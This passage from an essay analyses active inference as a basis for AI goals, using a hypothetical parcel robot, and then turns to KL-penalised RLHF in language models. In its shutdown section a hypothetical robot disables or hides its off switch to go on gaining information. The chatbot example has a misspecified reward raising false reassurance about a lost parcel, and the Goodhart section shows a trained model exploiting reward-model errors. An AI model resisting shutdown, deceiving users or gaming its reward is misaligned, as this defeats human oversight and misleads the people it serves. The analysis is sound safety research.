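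The expert runs in these experiments came from a public collection of trained reinforcement learning agents, which had learned the tasks from rewards. The results show that the method can recover a usable goal from behaviour that a good reward produced, but not how well it works with people, who make mistakes and disagree.

In inverse reinforcement learning, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, any behaviour is optimal if the reward is always zero. Shin and colleagues claim that their approach avoids this problem. It does give a more definite answer, because the data determine how often one observation followed another. But the answer describes what happened to the experts, which depends on the world as well as on what they wanted.

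Suppose the parcel robot learned from couriers who always hurried and collided as often as the fast plan does, on 4 percent of trips over wet floors and 0.5 percent over dry ones. The robot's learned preference for a collision would be eight times as high on a wet floor, so a collision there would be 2.1 nats less surprising. This difference would come only from how often the couriers collided, since they minded collisions no less on wet floors.

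A more recent method keeps the environment's reward and uses demonstrations to guide the agent towards it. Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*, give a simulated robot only five expert episodes. With so few examples, a robot that copies actions soon makes small errors, which lead it into situations the expert never faced, where it makes larger errors. Their agent therefore learns from successful runs, including its own during training, to predict a preferred sequence of states. Several routes can lead to the same goal, so the model makes several predictions and weights them according to the goal.

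The agent then calculates a "preference regret", the reward it predicts for the preferred state minus the reward it predicts for its own:

training reward = own reward − (preferred reward − own reward) + a small bonus for varied states

If the model predicts 0.6 for the agent's own state and 0.9 for the preferred one, the regret is 0.3 and the training reward before the bonus is 0.3. If the model predicts 0.9 for both states, that reward is 0.9.

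Both numbers in the regret are predictions of the environment's reward. The formula rearranges to twice the agent's reward minus the preferred reward, plus the bonus. When the agent's actions don't affect the preferred reward, the formula therefore ranks them only by the environment's reward and the bonus. The demonstrations can still help, because the agent takes the preferred state into account when it chooses an action. Nguyen and colleagues report that their method outperformed other leading methods for learning from demonstrations. But designers had to supply a reward and decide which runs counted as successes, so an error in either would carry over into the preferences.

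### Separating preferences from beliefs

Even perfect records of what people do don't show why they do it. Suppose a courier slows down at every doorway, which adds a minute to her trip but removes any risk of hitting someone. She might believe that the chance of a collision at full speed is 2 percent and consider a collision as bad as a 100-minute delay, or believe that the chance is 20 percent and consider a collision as bad as a 10-minute delay. In both cases, the expected harm from not slowing down is equivalent to a two-minute delay, so she slows down.

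A robot that learns from her needs to know which explanation is right. If it uses its own sensors to estimate a 2 percent chance of a collision, the first set of preferences gives an expected cost of two minutes, and it slows down as she does. The second gives 0.2 minutes, so it drives past the doorway at full speed. In that case, the robot becomes more dangerous because it combines preferences learned from a careful person with a better forecast than hers.

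*Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* argues that this problem is especially hard if human minds work as active inference describes. Motivations would then affect the world only through the same predictive models that contain a person's beliefs, so the two would be almost impossible to separate. For example, someone whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that bring about failure, because doing so reduces prediction error. The author calls this picture of the mind a best guess and admits to having no formal training in cognitive neuroscience.

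A commenter replied that standard expected utility theory already has this problem, so active inference doesn't introduce it. The commenter cited the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, which changes an agent's probabilities and utilities together while leaving all its choices the same. Rosas and colleagues describe a similar freedom between forecasts and returns. The commenter is right about cases like the courier's, where the robot might misjudge how strongly she wants to avoid a collision, because they involve nothing specific to active inference. But the person who expects to fail is a worse case, since a robot that took behaviour as evidence of preference could conclude that the person wants to fail.

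Designers can narrow the possibilities by finding out what people believe. If the courier says she expects a collision on 2 percent of fast passes, and she slows down, avoiding a collision must be worth more than 50 minutes to her. If she doesn't slow down at a quieter doorway, where she puts the chance at 0.5 percent, it must be worth less than 200 minutes. Each additional doorway can narrow the range, as long as she acts on the beliefs she states.

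This is harder when the person is also adapting to the machine. Murray-Smith and colleagues propose interactive systems that use an active inference model of the user to predict how the user will respond. The user also has a model of the system, so the system would have to estimate what the user wants, believes about the world and expects the system to do. They haven't built or tested such a system.

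Asking people what they prefer also influences their answers. The essay on predictive minds describes a person as a collection of parts that may want different things, and warns that carefully chosen questions can give some parts more influence than others. A courier may describe different priorities just after apologising for a late parcel than just after nearly knocking somebody over. A robot that decides when to ask could therefore affect which preferences it learns.

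## What the drive for information adds

The parcel robot's preference distribution is only part of its objective. Expected free energy also counts information gain, so a plan can score better because the robot would learn something from it, even if the plan brings the robot no closer to what its designers want.

### Checking before acting

The safety case for this drive is that an agent that knows it is uncertain will check before it acts. After seeing the shiny patch, the robot estimates a 43 percent chance that the floor is wet. Suppose it can test the floor with a moisture sensor before choosing a speed. The test would provide 0.68 nats of information. If stopping to test makes the robot late on an extra 5 percent of trips, the delay counts for only 0.11 nats against testing, so the robot stops. It then chooses the plan with the lower risk, which is the cautious plan if the floor is wet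 (0.045 nats against 0.142) and the fast plan if it is dry (0.040 against 0.045).

A reward maximiser may also check the floor, but only if the result could change its plan. With a penalty of 6.80 for a collision, the fast plan has the higher expected reward on both dry and wet floors, so a maximiser would not accept any delay to run the test. With a penalty of 20, the fast plan is better on a dry floor and the cautious plan is better on a wet one. Knowing which floor it is on then raises the robot's expected reward by 0.17, enough to justify the delay.

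Nuijten and colleagues write that planning methods based only on expected utility lack a principled mechanism for seeking information. This is true of planners that score fixed sequences of actions. A planner that works out how it would respond to each possible answer can calculate what the answer is worth, but this takes far more computation. Millidge and colleagues think that, to derive the best exploration from the goal itself, a planner would probably have to connect its time steps and represent how it will learn. The information term is a substitute for that calculation that takes less computation. It can also make a robot check when its designers have set the penalty for a collision too low, as in the first case.

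### The price of an answer

The substitute assigns value to information whether or not it is useful. Suppose the robot thinks a storeroom is equally likely to be empty or occupied, and its designers don't mind which it sees. The substitute still assigns a value of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to finding out, even if no parcel ever goes there.

A collision is 6.80 nats worse than an on-time delivery, so each extra percentage point of collision probability makes a plan 0.068 nats worse. Learning about the storeroom therefore offsets about ten extra percentage points. If the fast plan included a detour past the storeroom, the robot would accept a rise in collision probability from 2 to about 12 percent.

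The robot would accept more risk than that, because it also counts what it learns from seeing how the trip ends. A riskier trip has a less predictable ending, so the robot learns more from it, and the detour is worthwhile until the chance of a collision passes 17 percent. Ten unrelated answers like the one about the storeroom are worth 6.93 nats in total, more than the difference between a certain delivery and a certain collision.

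This exchange rate comes from measuring preferences and information in the same unit and giving them equal weight; nobody chose it. Champion and colleagues note that researchers can justify expected free energy by how plausible its formulations are, but designers can't determine from that plausibility how many collisions an answer is worth. Strengthening the preference against collisions changes the rate only slowly. If the designers cut the preferred probability of a collision from one in a thousand to one in a million, the storeroom still offsets about five percentage points of collision risk.

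The other terms influence the agent most where its preferences are weak. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, show this for the entropy of outcomes, which a matching agent also tries to increase. When one outcome is clearly best, the agent pursues it, but when several are about equally good, it tries to visit them all. They suggest this may be why people care more about variety in chocolate bars than in cars. If a designer expresses no preference about which offices the robot enters, these terms give it a reason to look into every one, even though the designer might expect it to ignore them.

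### Turning the drive down

The simplest remedy is to give information less weight. Walters and colleagues multiply the information term by 1/β, which for a softmax preference distribution has the same effect on the ranking of plans as multiplying the log preferences by β. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers to offset at most a tenth of a percentage point of collision risk, the designers would need a weight of about 0.01. The test for a wet floor would then be worth 0.007 nats, too little to outweigh the 0.11 penalty for the delay. A single weight can't discourage the detour to the storeroom without also discouraging the useful check.

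Designers can also change the weight by accident. Walters and colleagues propose calculating β from how desirable stakeholders consider the best and worst outcomes:

β = ln(desirability of best outcome / desirability of worst outcome) / (largest loss − smallest loss)

If the losses span a range of 6.80 and stakeholders call the best outcome 900 times as desirable as the worst, β is 1. If they say 810,000 times, β is 2, and information counts half as much relative to losses. Their answer therefore also affects how strongly the robot seeks information, although they were asked only about desirability.

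As a more selective remedy, the designers could count only information about things that matter for the job, such as wet floors and people behind doors. This keeps the useful checks, but the designers have to list those things in advance. They could also limit each plan's probability of collision before scoring it, using the kind of chance constraint that van de Laar and colleagues proposed. The robot could then no longer exceed that limit to gain information, but it could still sacrifice anything the designers had not limited, such as the privacy of people in their offices.

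Walters and colleagues also suggest replacing expected free energy with the free energy of the future in safety-critical applications. The free energy of the future discourages exploration because its information term has the opposite sign. They would keep expected free energy for fields such as research, corporate strategy and entertainment, where there is much to discover or mistakes do little harm.

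How strongly this discourages learning depends on how the designers specify the preferences. If p* covers the observations as a whole, as the parcel robot's does, the penalty for information cancels out and the robot is indifferent to learning. If the designers specify preferred readings separately for each state of the world, the penalty may not cancel, and the robot can do better by staying ignorant.

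Avoiding surprises in this way doesn't necessarily make the robot safer. The table below shows scores for the two original plans, with the same preferences and three ways of treating information gain. As before, the robot observes outcomes without error, and lower scores are better.

| Treatment of information gain | Fast plan | Cautious plan | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract it, as in expected free energy | 0.075 | 0.045 | cautious |
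| Ignore it | 0.308 | 0.551 | fast |
| Add it as a penalty | 0.540 | 1.058 | fast |

The penalty favours the fast plan because that plan's outcome is more predictable. Most of the cautious plan's uncertainty is about whether the parcel will be late, which is harmless, but the penalty counts it the same as any other uncertainty. A robot with this penalty would also have a reason not to test the floor. It would have another reason to cover its bumper sensor with foam, because the foam reduces what the robot learns from the fast plan by 0.097 nats.

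### Why the robot leaves the dark room

The dark room problem is the question of why an agent that minimises surprise doesn't stay where nothing happens. Animals leave because they get hungry and thirsty, but there is a more general answer. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the problem as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

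Friston, the physicist, distinguishes how variable an agent's sensations are from how surprising they are under the agent's model. A dark room makes sensations less variable for any agent, but it is unsurprising only to an agent that expects darkness. Someone who arrives for a football match and finds the ground empty is surprised, even though their sensations are monotonous. Friston adds that some animals are adapted to caves, and their models predict darkness.

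The parcel robot's dark room would be a cupboard where it could park all day. Staying there would make every parcel late, which has a risk of 2.31 nats under the original preferences, compared with 0.045 for the cautious plan. The robot leaves the cupboard because its designers gave "delivered" a preferred probability of 0.90. If they had specified preferences only about collisions, and given collisions a low enough preferred probability, it would have stayed.

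Schwartenbeck and colleagues call the dark-room problem a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* claims that adding expected free energy "elegantly solves" it, because humans don't expect to spend long periods in dark rooms, although bats might. Both answers depend on the agent's preferences, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the theory makes little sense without an independent source of goals or desires.

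Thornton, the information theorist in the 2012 conversation, presents this as a dilemma. If an agent may have any model, the claim that it minimises surprise is true by definition. If the agent has no substantive model, the claim implies that it will sit in the dark. Friston accepts that the claim is a tautology and compares it to natural selection, where the organisms that survive are the ones fit to survive. Clark, the philosopher, still worries that a principle compatible with so many ways of life explains little about any one of them.

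For biologists, this is a real dispute about how much the theory explains. The question is easier for engineers because they supply the preferences themselves, but they can't rely on surprise minimisation to choose sensible ones. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) considers an agent that is given no task and prefers whatever its own model predicts with most certainty. Such an agent would stay in the part of its environment where it expects the least surprise. To prevent this, the paper adjusts a scaling parameter so that the agent chooses actions that should improve its model.

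Curiosity can therefore get an agent out of a dark room, but it may also lead the agent to take risks. If a collision counts as 1,000 times as bad as a late parcel, a reward maximiser prefers staying in the cupboard to the cautious plan by 0.44 nats. But finding out how a cautious trip ends is worth 0.51 nats, so a robot that minimises expected free energy sets out. It accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone, partly because it can't predict whether the parcel will be late.

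An agent in a "dark room" can also be active. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) uses the term for any state in which an AI agent earns high internal rewards, such as cleaning dirty clothes for an agent trained to do laundry. The paper compares this to Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that makes as many paperclips as it can. An agent that strongly prefers a state has a reason to stop people from taking it out of that state.

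### Shutdown and gathering resources

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to favour the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Active inference seems close to this idea because it began as a theory of survival. In the 2012 conversation, Friston advised, "avoid surprises and you will last longer". But evolution selected animals' preferences because they helped animals survive, whereas a machine's preferences need not include its own survival.

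Roman Leventov, who writes about active inference for AI safety researchers, argues that minimising expected free energy is instrumental convergence in mathematical form. The theory doesn't specify how far ahead an agent should plan. Leventov considers the agent's whole lifetime the natural period, and an AI's lifetime may have no end. The total score over an endless future is infinite, so the agent can't minimise it. But it can make progress by learning to predict further ahead and to carry out its plans more reliably. These abilities help satisfy almost any preferences.

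The argument depends heavily on the planning horizon, which designers can choose. A robot that scores only its current trip gains nothing by preventing a shutdown next week. With a longer horizon, the part of the argument about preferences applies just as well to a reward maximiser. Expected free energy adds a reason to acquire the means of learning, even for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

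For example, a lit corridor scored 0.368 nats better than a dark one each time the robot looked at the floor. If the floor can change between visits, a robot planning 1,000 visits could improve its score by 368 nats if it installed a lamp or took one from somebody's office. That would offset 54 certain collisions at the original penalty.

The drive for information is limited in a world that doesn't change. If there are twenty unknown yes-or-no facts about a building, a robot can gain at most 13.9 nats of information from learning them, however long it operates. Once it knows them all, another lamp gives it no more information.

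Whether the robot accepts shutdown depends on how its designers score the time after shutdown. If the score stops at shutdown, the robot may seek shutdown. Risk and ambiguity are never negative, so 100 cautious trips add about 4.5 nats to the score, while an immediate shutdown adds none. If the robot also gets credit for learning its model, the score for a trip can become negative, which gives the robot a reason to keep running. The constant that made no difference when converting rewards into preferences matters here because the plans have different lengths.

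Suppose instead that being off is an outcome in p*. If the designers forget to include it, its preferred probability is zero and shutdown has an infinite penalty. If they give it a probability of 0.1 each evening, the robot tries to be off one evening in ten. If it knows the engineers intend to switch it off tonight, accepting has a risk of 2.30 nats and disabling the switch has a risk of 0.11 nats, so it disables the switch. If the engineers never use the switch, the robot does best by turning itself off one evening in ten. The distribution specifies how often the robot should be off, but the designers wanted the engineers to decide.

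The designers can get closer to that by making the preference conditional. They give "off" a preferred probability of 0.999 and "running" 0.001, given that someone has pressed the off button. They leave the press out of the target, so the robot has no preference about whether anyone presses the button. Running for a day after a press then scores 6.9 nats worse than being off. Judged by its preferences alone, the robot accepts shutdown, which one would not expect from Leventov's argument.

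The information term can reverse this, because a robot that is off learns nothing. The answers to ten yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to be yes or no, provide 6.93 nats of information. A robot that expected to learn that much each day would keep running after someone pressed the button. The prospect of a single answer would be enough for it to hide the button beforehand, because these preferences don't penalize hiding it.

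Including shutdown in the preference distribution changes the robot's incentive to avoid being turned off, but may not remove it, because the robot also values the information it would gain by running. Designers could treat a day spent off as if it provided as much information as a day spent running. To remove the incentive completely, they would need to estimate correctly how much the robot expected to learn.

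Leventov also suggests that an advanced AI might come to believe that it is an agent that minimises free energy, perhaps by reading the literature, and favour this belief over the preferences its designers gave it. This would not happen to the parcel robot, because its p* is separate from what it learns. It is more plausible for agents that learn their preferences from experience, like those that came to prefer falling into holes in FrozenLake. Leventov is unsure whether advanced AI systems must be active inference agents.

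### Aligning beliefs instead of goals

If an agent's goals are just some of its expectations, designers might do better to work on its beliefs. In *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*, Leventov argues that people should try to align the generative models of humans and AIs. His reason is that the states an active inference agent predicts along a plan may look like goals, but the agent can revise or abandon them at every step.

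He divides these models into methodology (how an agent reasons, including about ethics), science (how the world works) and facts (the world's current state). Methodology matters most to him, because agents that reason in the same way can come to agree about science, and then about the facts. If people and AIs agreed on all three, they should in principle make the same predictions and plans. If their methods differed, an agreement on goals would probably fail because each side would interpret the goals differently.

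This is partly right. People and the parcel robot could agree that parcels should be "delivered" and still disagree about whether leaving one outside a locked office counts. A robot with the right preferences will still drive too fast if it underestimates how slippery the floor is.

A commenter objected that identical agents can still conflict. If someone clones an agent and puts both copies in an environment with enough resources for only one, they have to compete. Two identical parcel robots that each want to charge their own battery would compete for a building's only charger, even though they would agree about every fact, including which of them was using it. Leventov agreed that this was a valid caveat and said that his post should have taken more account of game theory.

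Another difficulty is that the agent updates its predictions at each step but not p*. Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe an agent's beliefs about its goals as fixed and independent of sensory input. Two robots with the same forecasts but different p* can therefore choose different plans, just as raising β changed the parcel robot's choice.

Leventov could reply that deciding how bad a collision is belongs to ethics, which he includes in methodology. Agreement on methodology would then include agreement on p*, or at least on how to choose it. But if so, aligning beliefs includes aligning goals, and the designers still have to work out how bad a collision is and get the robot to act accordingly.

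## Target distributions in language models

Today's strongest AI systems are language models, which developers first train to predict text and then train further, partly by reinforcement learning. One common form of this further training moves a model toward a target distribution, although developers write down only a reward and the models don't normally have a preference distribution like the parcel robot's.

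### The target behind the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then learns to score well with the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

objective = average reward − λ × KL[trained model ‖ original model]

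Both models are probability distributions over answers, and λ is the penalty weight. (Most papers call it β, but it works in the opposite direction to the precision β.) Gottwald and Braun's softer anchor has the same form, with the original model as its reference distribution, so the best possible trained model follows the same rule:

target(answer) = original probability × exp(reward/λ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

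Suppose a customer asks a courier company's chatbot about a parcel the company has lost. The chatbot's original model answers honestly, "we don't know where it is", 80 percent of the time, and falsely, "it's on its way", 20 percent of the time. People who rated such answers liked reassurance, so the honest answer earns a reward of 1 and the false one earns 2.

If λ is 1, the honest answer has a weight of 0.8 × e¹ = 2.17 and the false one has 0.2 × e² = 1.48. Dividing by their sum, 3.65, gives the target probabilities in the second row of this table:

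| Penalty weight λ | Honest answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

With λ at 1, the target scores 1.295 on the objective, the unchanged model scores 1.2, and a model that always gives the false answer scores 0.39. The two models fall short of the target's score by 0.095 and 0.905, which equal their KL divergences from the target. Maximising the objective is therefore the same as minimising KL[trained model ‖ target], which has the same form as risk in active inference, and 1/λ corresponds to precision.

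Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the original model as a prior, the exponential of the reward as evidence and the target as the posterior. Without the KL penalty, the best model gives only the highest-scoring answer, or splits its answers among those tied for the highest score. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They credit the success of training with the penalty to minimising a divergence from the target, because other methods that do this work well without maximising a reward. They name active inference as one of the frameworks that already describe agents as minimising such a divergence.

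Under Korbak and colleagues' reading, if the chatbot gives the false answer too often, its developers can ask separately whether the target is wrong and whether training failed to reach it. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as λ.

Training may also stop well before it reaches the target. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that using an explicit penalty is often little different from stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the original. It cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the penalty increased the reward at a given distance but did not improve the quality that the reward was supposed to measure.

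### What this target leaves out

The chatbot's target is a distribution over its own outputs, whereas the parcel robot's p* is a distribution over what the robot later observes. Because p* assigns a probability to an on-time delivery, the robot has to predict whether each plan will achieve one. The chatbot's target assigns a probability to the sentence "it's on its way", and the chatbot can match that probability whether or not the parcel arrives. Later events, such as a click on a thumbs-up button, affect the target only if they affect the reward. The objective also has no information term, so the chatbot has no reason to ask for a tracking number unless asking earns reward.

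The reward used to define the target still has to be right. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal would have gone into the exponent with the rest of the reward. In the example, the penalty keeps the chatbot from always giving the false answer, but the misspecified reward still doubles that answer's frequency, from 20 to 40 percent.

To limit the false answer to 1 percent of responses, the developers would have to set its reward at least 3.2 below the honest answer's when λ is 1, or at least 1.6 below when λ is 0.5. If the original model gave the false answer half the time, the gap would have to be at least 4.6 when λ is 1. The right reward therefore depends on the penalty weight and on how often the original model gave the false answer, as well as on how bad a false answer is.

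Developers can also write the target without choosing a reward. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse, whose target assigns zero probability to any text containing a curse and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. This works if the developers have a rule for identifying what they want to exclude. A list of words might be enough to identify curses, but identifying a false reassurance would require information about where the parcel was.

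### Whether developers still use the penalty

Since 2022, developers have also used reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason, often on problems where a program can check the answer. Many use GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The original version of GRPO includes the KL penalty, but recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether they keep it.

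*BFS-PO* (2026) notes that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, removed the penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the penalty's weight to zero because the penalty limits the exploration a model needs to find new ways of reasoning. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) associates the penalty with learned reward models, whose training data come from the original model, and argues for dropping it when a program can check correctness directly. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because the original and trained models together didn't fit in the memory of the two processors available.

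Other training recipes keep the penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, gives it a weight of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation, and *iGRPO* (2026) applies it to each token in mathematical reasoning. In the experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty collapsed when reward came only at the end of a task, and its errors increased as training went on. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report from a large Chinese developer, keeps the penalty but finds that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics. This is one developer's practice, so it is limited evidence about how others train the strongest models.

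Without the penalty, there is no single target distribution. Suppose the original model gives one correct solution to a problem 30 percent of the time, another correct solution 10 percent of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. As the penalty's weight λ shrinks towards zero, the target approaches 75 percent for the first solution and 25 percent for the second, which is their original three-to-one ratio. At exactly zero, every split between the two correct solutions earns the same expected reward, including always giving the same one.

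*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that, even with a small positive weight, training may push the network towards a few correct answers if it can't represent the target exactly. The penalty meant to preserve variety then helps to reduce it. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes penalising only changes in how the model divides its probability among correct answers. A model that moved to the 75–25 split would then not be penalised for abandoning its wrong answers. In tests on several mathematics datasets, this version did better than an ordinary penalty of similar strength.

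The penalty may not work as intended, because developers have to estimate the divergence from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that one way of coding the estimate is equivalent to having no penalty. The version used in GRPO gives a biased gradient, so training doesn't exactly follow the stated objective. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a correction for this bias.

### When the penalty fails

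The penalty is mainly meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward model by keeping the trained model's output close to the kind of text the reward model learned from. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can fail completely. They treat the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error, and ask how often the original model produces answers whose reward has a very large error.

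The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a threshold t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1 is heavy-tailed, while one that exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ is light-tailed.

Now suppose the trained model gives answers with errors above t a fraction 1/t of the time, and otherwise behaves like the original. This raises the average reward by about 2 in the heavy-tailed case and about 1 in the light-tailed case, whatever the threshold. The KL divergence from the original model is very different in the two cases:

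| Threshold t | Heavy-tailed error | Light-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0059 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000013 nats | 1.00 nats |

If the reward errors have a heavy tail, the model can exploit larger errors less often and incur almost no penalty. By using a larger fraction, such as 100/t, and a high enough threshold, it can reach any average reward with arbitrarily little divergence. Its answers are almost always the same as before, so their true value hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

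With a light tail, a limit on the divergence also limits how much the average reward can rise. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the average true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues say real reward models seem to violate the independence assumption.

The result extends beyond KL divergence. If an agent instead picks at random among answers whose reward exceeds a threshold, heavy-tailed errors still remove the benefit as the threshold rises, under slightly stronger assumptions.

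The researchers tested two open reward models, with roughly 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test of the larger model on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would get an unusually high reward from the larger model. If a language model produced their highest-reward text 1 percent of the time, this would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These reward models therefore don't seem to allow the large reward gain for little divergence that the theorem describes. Even when errors are heavy-tailed, the theorem shows only that such an exploit exists, not that training would find it.

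According to Kwa and colleagues, a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. The reward ln p* is bounded when p* covers a fixed list of outcomes, but developers can get the same protection by capping the reward for each answer. Capping the average reward instead would make the problem worse. Once the average was near the cap, the model could gain more by reducing the penalty than by raising the reward, and with heavy-tailed errors it could reduce the penalty while still getting nearly all of its extra reward from errors.

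A cap wouldn't have helped the courier's chatbot, whose rewards were only 1 and 2.

### Language models that use expected free energy

Some agents built from language models are described as choosing actions by expected free energy. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes PUMA, a counselling system that models its user much as Murray-Smith and colleagues had proposed. The hidden state is the client's readiness to change a habit, which can be at the precontemplation, contemplation or preparation stage. After each message, PUMA updates its estimate of the client's stage and its predictions of how the client will respond. It then chooses a type of reply, such as an open question or information, and writes the reply.

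PUMA's formula for choosing an action has two terms. The first is the expected uncertainty about the client's next stage after the client responds, and the second is the average surprise of that response under a preference distribution. The first term simplifies information gain. Luo and colleagues leave out the uncertainty before the response, arguing that it varies little between actions. When it does vary, the simplified score can favour the wrong action. For example, a remark that was certain to put a client off would leave no uncertainty about the next stage, so it would score as well on this term as a question that completely revealed the client's stage.

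Under the printed instructions for choosing an action, the language model must consider what it still needs to learn, what would "best advance the patient toward change", and whether it is repeating itself, and then name one action. The instructions contain no preference distribution, and they don't include the weights in the paper's settings, which are 0.4 for information and 0.6 for preferences. The preference is therefore a phrase in English, and what counts as advancing the patient depends on the language model's earlier training.

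Luo and colleagues tested PUMA with simulated clients, using two language models of about 8 billion parameters each. With Qwen3-8B, 75.9 percent of clients reached the preparation stage, compared with 52.0 percent for the best competing system. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83.0 and 59.0 percent. Removing the expected free energy step lowered PUMA's result with Qwen3-8B to 62.1 percent. The percentages for that model fit a sample of 29 clients, in which case the drop would be four clients.

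The simulated clients became readier to change when the counsellor's words resembled sentences in their profiles about beliefs, motivations and acceptable plans. A larger language model rated PUMA's counselling as better than that of the human counsellors in the original transcripts. Luo and colleagues caution that the simulations are not direct evidence of clinical effectiveness. The tests also don't show whether the system pursues the right goal, since success meant moving clients towards change even if they had a good reason not to change.

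### The scale of active inference agents

Agents that calculate expected free energy from an explicit model still work on much smaller problems than language models do. *JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark intended to move the field beyond simple environments. Earlier active inference agents had played games like Pong on grids as small as five squares by six. In JAXbounce, the agent slides a bat to meet a falling ball in a continuous world described by 15 numbers. It observes either four numbers or a greyscale image of up to 64 by 64 pixels.

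Kaul and colleagues use a preference distribution that is a bell curve over a single signal, which rises as the bat and ball come together. The curve is centred on 1, although the signal peaks at about 0.5 even with perfect contact. This mismatch doesn't matter in the main experiments, because they leave out the information term and the agent picks the plan with the highest expected log preference. The agent is therefore effectively a reward maximiser. They tested the information term separately, in a version where the agent had to infer how much friction was slowing its bat.

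The agents that saw images did worse as the images got larger. With clean images and a ball falling straight down at a constant speed, they caught 93 percent of balls at 16 by 16 pixels and 83 percent at 64 by 64. When the ball fell at an angle and an unknown speed, they caught 83 percent at the smaller size and 33 percent at the larger. A typical trial covers 2.5 seconds of play and requires about 4.5 million passes through the agent's model. Kaul and colleagues list this computation as a limitation and intend to look for more efficient ways to choose which plans to evaluate.

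In *BRAIN*, Basaran, Maier and Dressler (2026) built an agent that divides a mobile network's radio capacity among broadband, urgent messages and large numbers of small devices, and ran it on a testbed rather than a live network. They wrote the service targets as prior beliefs, for example that the queue of urgent messages should stay short. In their reinforcement learning formulation, the reward was a weighted sum of broadband speed, queue length and successful transmissions. They report that BRAIN was up to 28.3 percent more robust to sudden changes in traffic than the agents they compared it with, without retraining. This is evidence that it adapts well, but people had to decide what good service meant to write either the prior beliefs or the reward.

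*EcoNet* (Boik, Esterhuysen and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic data to simulate a one-room home where one agent controls the thermostat and another the battery. Each agent has three possible actions. The thermostat agent's preferred temperature depends on the price of electricity and whether it expects anyone to be in the room, while the battery agent prefers low costs and emissions. This can create a conflict between keeping the room warm and keeping the electricity bill low. The paper connects this conflict to AI governance, because legal, ethical and cultural norms can also conflict, but it doesn't simulate conflicts between norms.

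None of these projects reports an alignment test on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable language models available. They also don't compare how often agents do something their designers didn't want when one group of designers writes rewards and another writes preference distributions.
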